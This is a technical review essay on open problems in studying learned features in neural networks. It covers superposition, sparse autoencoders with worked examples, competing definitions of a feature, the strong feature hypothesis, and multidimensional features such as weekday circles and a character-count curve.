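# Open problems in studying learned features in neural networks

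## Background: directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations that trained neural networks use to turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process that sets a network's millions or billions of numerical weights, but they don't write the computations themselves, and even they don't know what the weights mean. To explain a network, researchers need parts they can study one at a time. A leading candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in Arabic. Researchers still disagree about how to define a feature precisely, but much recent work consists of listing features.

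### Neurons and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer holds a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model has one at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space. In many layers, each entry is the output of a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

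Each neuron defines one axis of the activation space, and early interpretability researchers hoped that each axis would represent one feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares this hope to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system.

Trying to understand a network by interpreting its neurons one at a time mostly failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. These four have no sensible property in common, so a researcher who sees the neuron fire learns little about the input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

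A neuron's axis is only one direction in activation space, though, and a vector that mixes many neurons is a direction too. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features lie along directions of this general kind and that their contributions simply add up:

$$a(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here a(x) is the activation for input x, f_j(x) is the value of feature j (zero when the feature is absent), w_j is the direction of that feature, and M is the unknown number of features. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from the features' values to the activation, to be linear. Computing a feature's value, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, may still take a long nonlinear computation.

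*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect networks to store features as directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, while a feature stored another way would take several. The paper also cites older evidence from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen".

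Superposition is the proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a network fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, from which their values can still be read. If this is right, many neurons must help represent several features at once.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two features lie along perpendicular directions, both rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions do not overlap and no information is lost.

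Training can even favour polysemantic neurons where superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must guess among three tokens in the other three quarters of cases, and its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. After experiments supported the same conclusion, they stopped trying to train language models with monosemantic neurons and instead analysed ordinary models after training.

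### The sparse autoencoder

Someone who analyses a trained network has only its activations, and must infer both the feature directions and the feature values from them. With more features than dimensions this looks hopeless, since many combinations of values give the same activation. What rescues it is sparsity. If only a few features are active on any one input, most of the combinations drop out. Mathematicians call the task sparse dictionary learning, and the usual tool for it in interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary of directions. It has two halves:

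$$\text{encoder:}\quad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ua + b) \qquad\qquad \text{decoder:}\quad \hat{a} = Dz + c$$

The encoder turns the n numbers of the activation a into N numbers z, one for each latent, as researchers call the units of the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction â. The vectors b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts U, D, b and c over a large number of activations to minimise

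$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent and is weighted by λ. The columns of D have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match.

The researcher chooses the dictionary size, N, and usually makes it much larger than n. N is not an estimate of M. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. A higher λ usually lowers L0 and worsens the reconstruction.

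In a small example, the activation has two entries, a = (2, 0.5), and the dictionary has three latents with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its rows and an offset of −0.5 for each latent, with c = 0 and λ = 1.

The products of the activation with the three directions are 2, 0.5 and −1.6. The offset lowers them to 1.5, 0 and −2.1. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so z = (1.5, 0, 0) and only one latent is active. The decoder returns 1.5 × d₁ = (1.5, 0), which leaves a residual error of (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5. Adding the penalty of 1.5 gives a loss of 2.0.

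The value 1.5 is too low. A value of 2 would halve the squared error to 0.25, but it would also raise the penalty to 2 and the total to 2.25. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE toward values that are too low, an effect that researchers call shrinkage.

When the same SAE receives the activation (−1.2, −1.6), which is twice d₃, only the third latent responds, again at 1.5. Three latents can therefore work in two dimensions, but the readings become less accurate when the first and third properties occur together. For example, twice d₁ plus twice d₃ is (0.8, −1.6), and for this activation the encoder returns 0.3 for each of the two latents instead of 1.5. The directions point partly against each other, so each property lowers the reading of the other. This effect, called interference, does little harm only as long as the two properties rarely occur together.

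Some algorithms for this problem are stronger than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose encoder is a single matrix followed by a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the SAE, partly because it handles very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot read. The SAE's encoder should have abilities similar to those of an ordinary network layer, though this is an inference from their similar structure rather than a test result.

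Later designs change the encoder, the penalty or the target. Shi and colleagues describe these among others:

- A TopK SAE keeps only the k latents with the largest values on each input, so the researcher sets L0 directly.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes values above it at full size.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must rebuild the activation without help from the rest.
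- A transcoder reads the input of one block of the network and predicts the block's output, and so approximates a computation where an SAE only rebuilds a state.
- A crosscoder has latents that read from and write to several layers at once.

Researchers report two measurements for almost every dictionary. The first is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reconstructs. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If the first activation above were typical and the mean were zero, explained variance would be 1 − 0.5/4.25, or about 88%.

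The other measurement is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction â replaces the activation at one layer and the remaining layers run on it. Researchers often rescale the increase in loss so that 100% means no increase and 0% means the same increase as knocking out the activation altogether. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the activation knocked out and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that percentages are not comparable between teams that knock out an activation by setting it to zero and teams that set it to its average.

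The two measurements can give different results because squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it.

### From a toy model to 34 million latents

Olshausen and Field studied sparse coding in the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the layers of a language model in 2021. Interest grew after Elhage and colleagues published their toy-model report in September 2022. They trained very small networks to pass a list of made-up features through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, so the true features were known, which is unusual. In one case, the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features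 in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This clearly demonstrated that training can produce superposition. It left open whether training does so in real networks, and the report called it "very unclear what to generalize". *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the toy model with all features equally important and distinguishes a partial phase, in which directions already overlap but the network still fails to represent some features.

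Dictionaries for language models followed in the autumn of 2023, from two groups at nearly the same time. Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from their small model. Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one of which tracks Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent's direction combines at least 27 neurons. When they searched the top twenty examples of each neuron for Arabic text, they found only one example, so inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the property. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded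 a latent whose activity correlates with the first at 0.91. The result is impressive, but they chose this latent, along with a few others, because it was easy to check.

Researchers then trained larger dictionaries. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. In the same year, Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of those latents ever became active. These sizes do not show how many features a model has. Lieberum and colleagues, who released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, likewise noted that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. Researchers have since extended the approach from activations to computations, using transcoders that span many layers, and in 2026 several groups audited the scores used to judge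 dictionaries.

### The published lists of open problems

Elhage and colleagues ended their report with a list of questions, including whether a statistical test could detect superposition, how many features to expect in a layer, and whether superposition goes away in larger networks. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, published a much longer agenda for the whole field. They divide explaining a network into three tasks: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Feature dictionaries belong to the first task, and Sharkey and colleagues write in one heading that current methods for it "lack solid theoretical foundations".

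In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reviewed fifty questions from the two lists, taking from the agenda only those about superposition.

| Verdict | Questions | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 2 | Can dictionary learning run on a leading model's activations? (It can.) |
| Answered negatively | 6 | Does it return the model's own directions? |
| Reformulated | 3 | How many features does a model have? |
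| Partly answered | 31 | How many features can a layer of a given width carry? |
| Open | 8 | Can superposition be eliminated, and not just reduced? |

This tally comes from the survey itself, and others might grade the answers differently. The survey's table prints only seventeen of the fifty. Three of the six entries in the "negative" group carry weaker labels, such as "mixtures can occur", and the survey restricts all six to the settings that researchers have analysed so far. The two positive answers are that large dictionaries are feasible and that a version of the toy model has an exact mathematical solution. Neither settles whether a dictionary trained on a real network contains that network's features.

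Many of the open problems concern three questions. Are features the right units for explaining a network? How can a researcher tell a real feature from an artifact of the method, such as one caused by the sparsity penalty? Do the features found so far cover what the model has learned?

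## What counts as a feature

Researchers need to agree on what a feature is before they can decide whether features are the right units, and they haven't yet. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to: a neuron, a direction in activation space, a latent of a sparse autoencoder, or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces a particular behaviour). The paper attributes these different uses to real disagreement about the level at which to analyse a network.

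Part of the difficulty is that the word "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes means a part of the network, such as a direction, and sometimes means what that part represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle of a representation and what it represents its content. For example, asking which properties of its users a language model represents is a question about content, while asking how it stores them is a question about vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using "feature" for the pattern in the input and "feature vector" for its direction, but this doesn't settle which patterns count as features.

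### Six definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any. The broadest counts every function of the input as a feature. They objected that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two features.

A narrower definition includes only properties that humans can interpret, but a network may learn properties that nobody understands yet. For example, AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described.

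Toy Models of Superposition provisionally defines a feature as a property of the input that any large enough network would reliably represent with a neuron of its own. This definition excludes arbitrary mixtures of properties but allows features that nobody understands. The paper calls the definition slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply because nobody knows how large is large enough. Bricken and colleagues found that training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition, so a larger network might have room to give every property its own neuron and still not do so.

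Much practical work treats a feature as a direction in activation space. But a space with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so this definition needs a rule for picking out the ones that matter.

One such rule is to choose the units that give the shortest description of the activations. Smith's 2024 post *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives an example. A model represents each coloured shape by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. A dictionary for these activations could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, recording which latents are active takes about 3.17 bits per input with either dictionary (2 × log₂ 3 for the six, log₂ 9 for the nine). But six directions take less space to write down than nine, so the six-latent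 dictionary gives the shorter description.

The remaining definition, the causal one, counts a variable as a feature if later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) combines this with the geometric definition. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and affects how the model behaves with respect to that concept. A concept can be any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a name for it, although elsewhere the survey ties features to "human-interpretable" concepts.

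None of these definitions is as precise as a mathematician would like. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) makes the same criticism of interpretability and contrasts it with deep learning theory, which does have a precise definition. Theorists use the neural tangent kernel, which compares how a network's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. They say the network is learning features if this kernel changes during training. However, this definition doesn't give researchers a list of properties to inspect, and the paper concedes that the definition offers "limited interpretability".

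### Four hard cases

The definitions agree on easy examples such as the latent for Arabic script. They come apart on harder ones:

- **A readable property that the network never uses.** A probe is a readout trained on labelled examples of a named property. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, so a probe can succeed on a property that does no work.
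- **A variable that the network uses but that has no human name.** Smith gives the related example of the counter in a program's loop, which keeps track of how many times the loop has run. It matters to the computation, but matches nothing in the program's input or output.
- **A random direction that looks meaningful.** Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.
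- **A concept spread over many directions.** Researchers can push a chat model toward or away from refusing a request by moving its activations along a single direction. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not be all there is to refusal, since other layers or curved structures may also carry it.

The table applies each definition as worded.

| A feature is... | Readable, never used | Used, no human name | Random, looks meaningful | Spread over many directions |
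|---|---|---|---|---|
| a property humans can interpret | Yes | No | Yes, if a label seems to fit | One feature |
| any function of the input | Yes | Yes | Yes | One, plus all its parts |
| a direction in activation space | Yes, if it has a direction | Yes, if it has a direction | Yes | Several features |
| what a large enough network gives a neuron | Unknown | Probably | Probably not | Depends on the larger network |
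| a unit of the shortest description | Yes, if it shortens the description | Yes, if it shortens the description | Probably not | Whichever count is shorter |
| a variable later layers use | No | Yes | Only if later layers use it | Depends on how later layers read it |

The causal definition handles these cases best when the goal is to explain a computation. It excludes properties the network doesn't use, and it doesn't depend on which properties humans have words for. But almost any change to an activation changes the output a little, so researchers must decide how large and how specific an effect has to be to show that the network uses a property.

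### Six levels of claim

Someone who says that a network "has a feature" for French might mean that a probe can detect French text, or that the network relies on a French direction to choose its next word. These claims need different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

1. **Represented:** some readout predicts the feature's value from the activation better than a guess made without it.
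2. **Readable:** a readout of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the value to a stated accuracy.
3. **Identified:** a method recovers the direction along which the network writes the feature, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale.
4. **Substitutable:** the network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation.
5. **Causally used:** removing or adding the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researcher proposed.
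6. **Mechanistically faithful:** the explanation correctly predicts what happens in new situations, both inside the network and in its behaviour.

It is possible to reach level 4 without reaching level 3, so a higher level does not always include the lower ones. Reaching one level also does not guarantee reaching the next.

A failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. Suppose a one-dimensional layer stores the difference between two independent on-off features, each active with probability p. Each feature contributes half of the variance in the stored number, so the best linear readout explains exactly half of a feature's variance, however rare the features are. This is better than guessing but fails any demanding standard of accuracy. A readout with a ReLU errs only when both features are active, and it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05.

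A probe can recover a feature's value perfectly without matching the direction along which the network writes that feature. Suppose a network writes "French" along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe with direction (1, −0.75) recovers the value of "French" perfectly, because its dot product with the "legal text" direction is zero. But the probe points about 37 degrees away from the "French" direction, so a researcher who took the probe's direction for the network's own would be wrong.

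A researcher can identify a feature correctly even if it cannot substitute for the full activation. For example, if someone recovered only the direction for Arabic script, and recovered it exactly, a reconstruction from that direction would lose nearly everything in the activation.

A dictionary's latents can substitute for a network's activations without being causally used. For example, a dictionary could have two latents for every neuron, one for the neuron's positive values and one for its negative values. It would reconstruct every activation exactly, so replacing the activations with its output would change nothing. But because the dictionary only copies the neurons, its perfect reconstruction is no evidence that any latent has the effect its label suggests.

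A feature can affect a model's behavior without faithfully describing the mechanism behind it. Steering along the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses, but an account of refusal built on that direction may not correctly predict how the model handles new kinds of request. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience of how an intervention can mislead. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but the bird's singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the region itself does. Removing an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) from a neural network can mislead in a similar way, because later components can partly compensate for the loss.

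### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers accept that networks have some features in the stronger senses above. A much more ambitious claim is that features are all there is. Smith distinguishes a weak linear representation hypothesis, on which some or many of the features that a network uses lie along directions, from a strong one, on which all or nearly all do. The strong feature hypothesis adds further assumptions to the strong version. It has four premises:

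1. Everything that the network represents and uses lies along directions in its activations.
2. A layer can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions.
3. Each direction stands for one property that a human can understand in isolation.
4. The network's computation consists of these features acting on one another, and whatever is left over is close to noise.

If all four are true, a large enough list of features, together with their interactions, describes the network completely. Someone worried about dangerous behaviour could then check every feature on the list, a strategy known as enumerative safety. Smith doubted that many people would defend all of this if asked directly, but he thought plans like enumerative safety assumed it.

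Smith accepts the weak hypothesis and does not dispute the second premise. His first objection to the third is that it is unclear what counts as a single property. "Dog" might be a single property or a compound of breeds, and there is no criterion for deciding whether a network should have a latent for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. The loop counter raises a different problem, because it could have its own direction and still make no sense in isolation. Smith also describes latents in small language models that help a circuit track whether a noun is singular or plural. Many of these latents appear to respond to something more specific in the texts that activate them most, so a researcher who labelled them from those texts alone would miss their role in the circuit.

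He challenges the first premise with an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it explicitly anywhere. If a chess player looks up the rule for moving a knight in an inner description, something still has to apply that description, and at some point there must be machinery that produces legal moves without consulting another description. Similarly, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a long search found better positions after it, and that reason need not be stored in any single number inside the program.

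The chess example proves that such tacit knowledge is possible, but it gives little evidence of how common it is in language models. AlphaZero searches by design, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The loop counter is a thought experiment, so it gives little evidence of this either. The objections are therefore stronger against the hope of a guaranteed complete list of features than against the hope of finding many useful ones, and Smith makes the same distinction.

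Readers of the post asked Smith whether anything could refute the strong view. One suggested that existing methods cannot distinguish a network with no such features from one whose features humans cannot understand. Smith answered that a mechanism that clearly did something, but that researchers could not describe in terms of single directions, would be strong evidence against the view. He added that defenders could always save it by defining "feature" more loosely. Another reader asked whether a language model's MLP layers, which apply nonlinear functions to activations, were already such mechanisms. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. The same reader raised perhaps the strongest objection to the fourth premise, that the premise has little content if features may interact through any nonlinear function.

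In a later review of his own post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that the strong hypothesis "is wrong". He was most persuaded by a regress like the one in the chess example. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. He called this objection probably fatal to any version that includes the third premise. It is certainly fatal to a bare list of labels. A defender could still answer that the interactions in the fourth premise explain the understanding, but then the list is only a start and most of the work is describing the interactions.

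Smith also judged that the strong view had become much less common since 2024 and that researchers now use SAEs more for exploration than to find a network's true variables. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the strong view's first premise, the linear representation hypothesis. They call it a useful approximation in some settings but cite substantial evidence against it as a universal law.

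### The unit as a hypothesis

If researchers can't assume that features are the right unit, they need evidence for choosing them. Hu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to pick a unit, find something interesting with it, and then conclude that the network is organised at that level. They propose treating the unit as a hypothesis and cite evidence against any fixed choice. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that respond selectively to it. In artificial networks, a neuron's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much it matters for the task. Yet other researchers have found single neurons that humans can interpret and that change a model's behaviour when manipulated.

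To test a choice of unit, a researcher first states exactly which behaviour needs explaining, then checks smaller and larger units. A researcher who has found a selective neuron checks whether the other neurons can still perform the computation without it, and one who has found a pattern across many neurons checks whether a few of them would be enough. For example, if one direction is the whole unit for refusal, a model without that direction should no longer be able to refuse. If the model still refuses some requests, the unit is too small.

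Such tests may not yield a single best answer. Hu and colleagues allow that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. On this view, the best way to divide a network depends partly on the researcher's purpose, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level.

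### Network, training data or observer

The definitions also differ in what they make features depend on. If a feature is a property that humans can interpret, it depends on the observer. If it is a property that any large enough network would represent with a dedicated neuron, it depends mostly on the training data. If it is a variable that later layers use, it depends on the particular network, whether or not anyone understands it.

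In the coloured-shapes example, the shortest description of the data can differ from how the network represents it. Suppose a researcher collects activations only from red circles, blue squares and green triangles. Three latents are then enough to describe the data, at about 1.58 bits per input, so the six-latent dictionary is no longer the shortest. But the network hasn't changed, and it still has separate directions for colour and shape. The researcher could discover the mistake by showing the network a blue circle, but would have to think of trying that combination.

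Bricken and colleagues found matching Arabic latents in two separately trained models, which suggests that the property comes from the data. But the same method produced both dictionaries, so some of the agreement could come from the method.

It is not obvious what determines the content of even a single direction in a single network. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. The answer could be the inputs that activate it or the behaviour it produces, and these can suggest different labels. If a latent responded to both Arabic and Persian text but only made the model write Arabic words, a researcher would label it "Arabic script" based on its inputs but "Arabic language" based on its effects.

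## Whether a feature is a single direction

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims: that the contributions of different features add up, and that each contribution lies along a single direction, so that one number gives the feature's value. It is possible to keep the addition and give up the single direction:

$$a(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{M} W_j\, f_j(x)$$

Here f_j(x) is a short list of numbers instead of one number, and W_j is a matrix with one column per number. If every list has length one, this is the original formula. A feature with two numbers occupies a plane in activation space. That plane can always be described as two one-dimensional features, one for each axis, so researchers need a rule for when that description is wrong.

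### When two numbers make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a statistical rule for whether a feature is reducible. A feature is reducible if its coordinates can be rotated, shifted and split into two groups, a and b, in a way that makes it either separable or a mixture, and irreducible otherwise. It is separable if a and b are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be a separable pair. It is a mixture if b is exactly zero on some share of the inputs and the feature never takes the same values on the other inputs. A dog's breed, with a separate direction for each breed, would be a mixture, because a dog has only one breed.

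A feature whose values are spread evenly around a circle is irreducible. Its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are not independent, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. Rotating the circle doesn't make them independent. The feature isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points.

Seven points on a circle, one for each weekday, are a less clear case, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the values. Real data also never fit either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores. One is the mutual information between the coordinates (how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other), minimized over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around some line. These scores measure degrees of irreducibility, but they describe only the distribution of values,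 not whether the network uses the plane as a unit, which is a causal question.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, the activations rebuilt from three of the groups lay in order around circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

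They then tested whether models calculate with the circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. A circle in a model's activations is therefore not evidence that the model can use it to do arithmetic.

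Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the word for the starting day in the two models that can do the task. They fitted a linear map from the activation's five main directions of variation to a circle, moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. If the model uses the position in this plane to determine the day, it should now answer as if the prompt had named the new day. In early layers, the intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the position's angle.

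A map with five inputs has a lot of freedom to place seven points on a circle, so the researchers might have imposed the circle by fitting the map. The plane from the SAE latents is some evidence against this, because they found it without using labels for the days and it worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored on average 2.01 higher than the old one with the SAE plane and 2.58 higher with the fitted map. At layer 6, the layer-8 SAE plane still worked, with a margin of 2.32, while the map fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

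Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed most of them. Later work supports the second explanation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures and colours as curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from one value to the next changes the model's predictions smoothly.

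### A curve for counting characters

Days and months suit a circle because they repeat, but a single direction might seem ideal for a count, which doesn't. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

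When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to account for 95% of its variation. A linear probe still predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would look like strong evidence for a single direction. Removing the six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Changing the position on the curve, within the same six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

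Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one direction would not be enough. The first is that if 150 counts lie along one line, either neighbouring counts are very close together or the largest counts need very long vectors. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

The second reason is computational. An attention head compares positions by taking dot products. If the count and the line width were each a single number, their product would grow with the count. For a width of 50, it would be larger at 60 characters than at 49, so a head could not use it to detect that the limit is near. If counts and widths are instead vectors along a curve, a head can rotate one set so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product then peaks just before the limit. The researchers found heads that do this. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity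 between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25, and afterwards it reaches nearly 1 at the right offset. This is better evidence for a multidimensional unit than the shape alone, because the computation depends on the extra dimensions.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a follow-up, offers weaker support. It compares ways of training a model to break lines. Training the count representation toward an idealised helix left an average error of 7.3 characters, slightly better than the 7.9 from training it to predict the count by regression. Training directly on the task did much better, with an average error of 4.6 characters.

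Ordinary latents can also describe the curve. From a dictionary of 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues picked ten that respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. Usually two are active at once, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. The researchers regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, but think the latents split it into many small pieces and so make the computation harder to follow.

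### How a dictionary breaks up a circle

A small example shows why a dictionary might break up a curve. Suppose a feature's values cover a circle of radius one, and a dictionary has N evenly spaced directions in the circle's plane. If only one latent can be active at a time, the best reconstruction uses the direction nearest to the value. The error is the sine of the angle between the value and that direction. It is largest halfway between two directions, where it equals sin(π/N).

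Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the circle exactly if two latents can be active at once. Every point lies between two of the directions, and the point halfway between them is their sum. Two directions would not be enough, because latents can't take negative values.

However, sparse training adds a penalty for the second active latent. The loss in the table is the average squared error plus an assumed penalty of 0.1 for each active latent.

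| Directions | Active latents | Worst error | Average squared error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.164 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.023 | 0.123 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

The exact solution has the highest loss. Switching off its second latent wherever that reduces the loss lowers it only to about 0.18. A penalty on the sum of the latents' values, as in the standard SAE, is also lower with more directions. The values in an exact reconstruction sum to 1.65 on average with three directions, but to only 1.02 with twelve directions and two neighbours active.

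An SAE can reduce its loss by covering one feature with many local latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this in toy SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle, although the gain was slight. In a real SAE with a limited number of latents, the extra latents could displace latents for rarer features.

Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent curved features in a real language model and distinguished three outcomes. An SAE captures a curved feature if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, as the three directions do. It shatters the feature if nearly separate sets of latents cover different parts. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping latents contribute and no small group is enough to reconstruct the feature.

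Researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curved feature, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the feature occupies, so these SAEs spread curved features across more latents than the features have dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. A researcher who read these latents one by one might conclude that the model stores the digit and the decade separately, when it could equally be storing the year as a position on one curve.

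Steering by turning up one local latent can push an activation off the curve instead of along it, which may explain some of the disappointing results of steering with single latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries may also differ between training runs partly because many sets of local latents cover the same curve equally well.

Researchers can try to reassemble the pieces afterwards, but the result depends on the method. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. That can work for seven directions around a circle, where neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but not for three, where every pair has a similarity of −0.5. On days, colours and temperatures in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues got cleaner groups by looking at which latents fire together or exclude one another. They still call this a workaround, because latents that respond to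 several things make the groups less distinct.

### Blocks of directions as units

The alternative is to train a dictionary whose units each have several dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and penalise the number of active blocks rather than active directions. An active block's coordinates can take any values, positive or negative. The length of the block's contribution gives the feature's strength, and its position within the block gives the feature's value. For a weekday circle, one block could encode both that the text mentions a day and which day it is.

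On artificial data made by adding up known shapes, the blocks recovered each shape's contribution with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a standard SAE. The blocks assume that data is built this way, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

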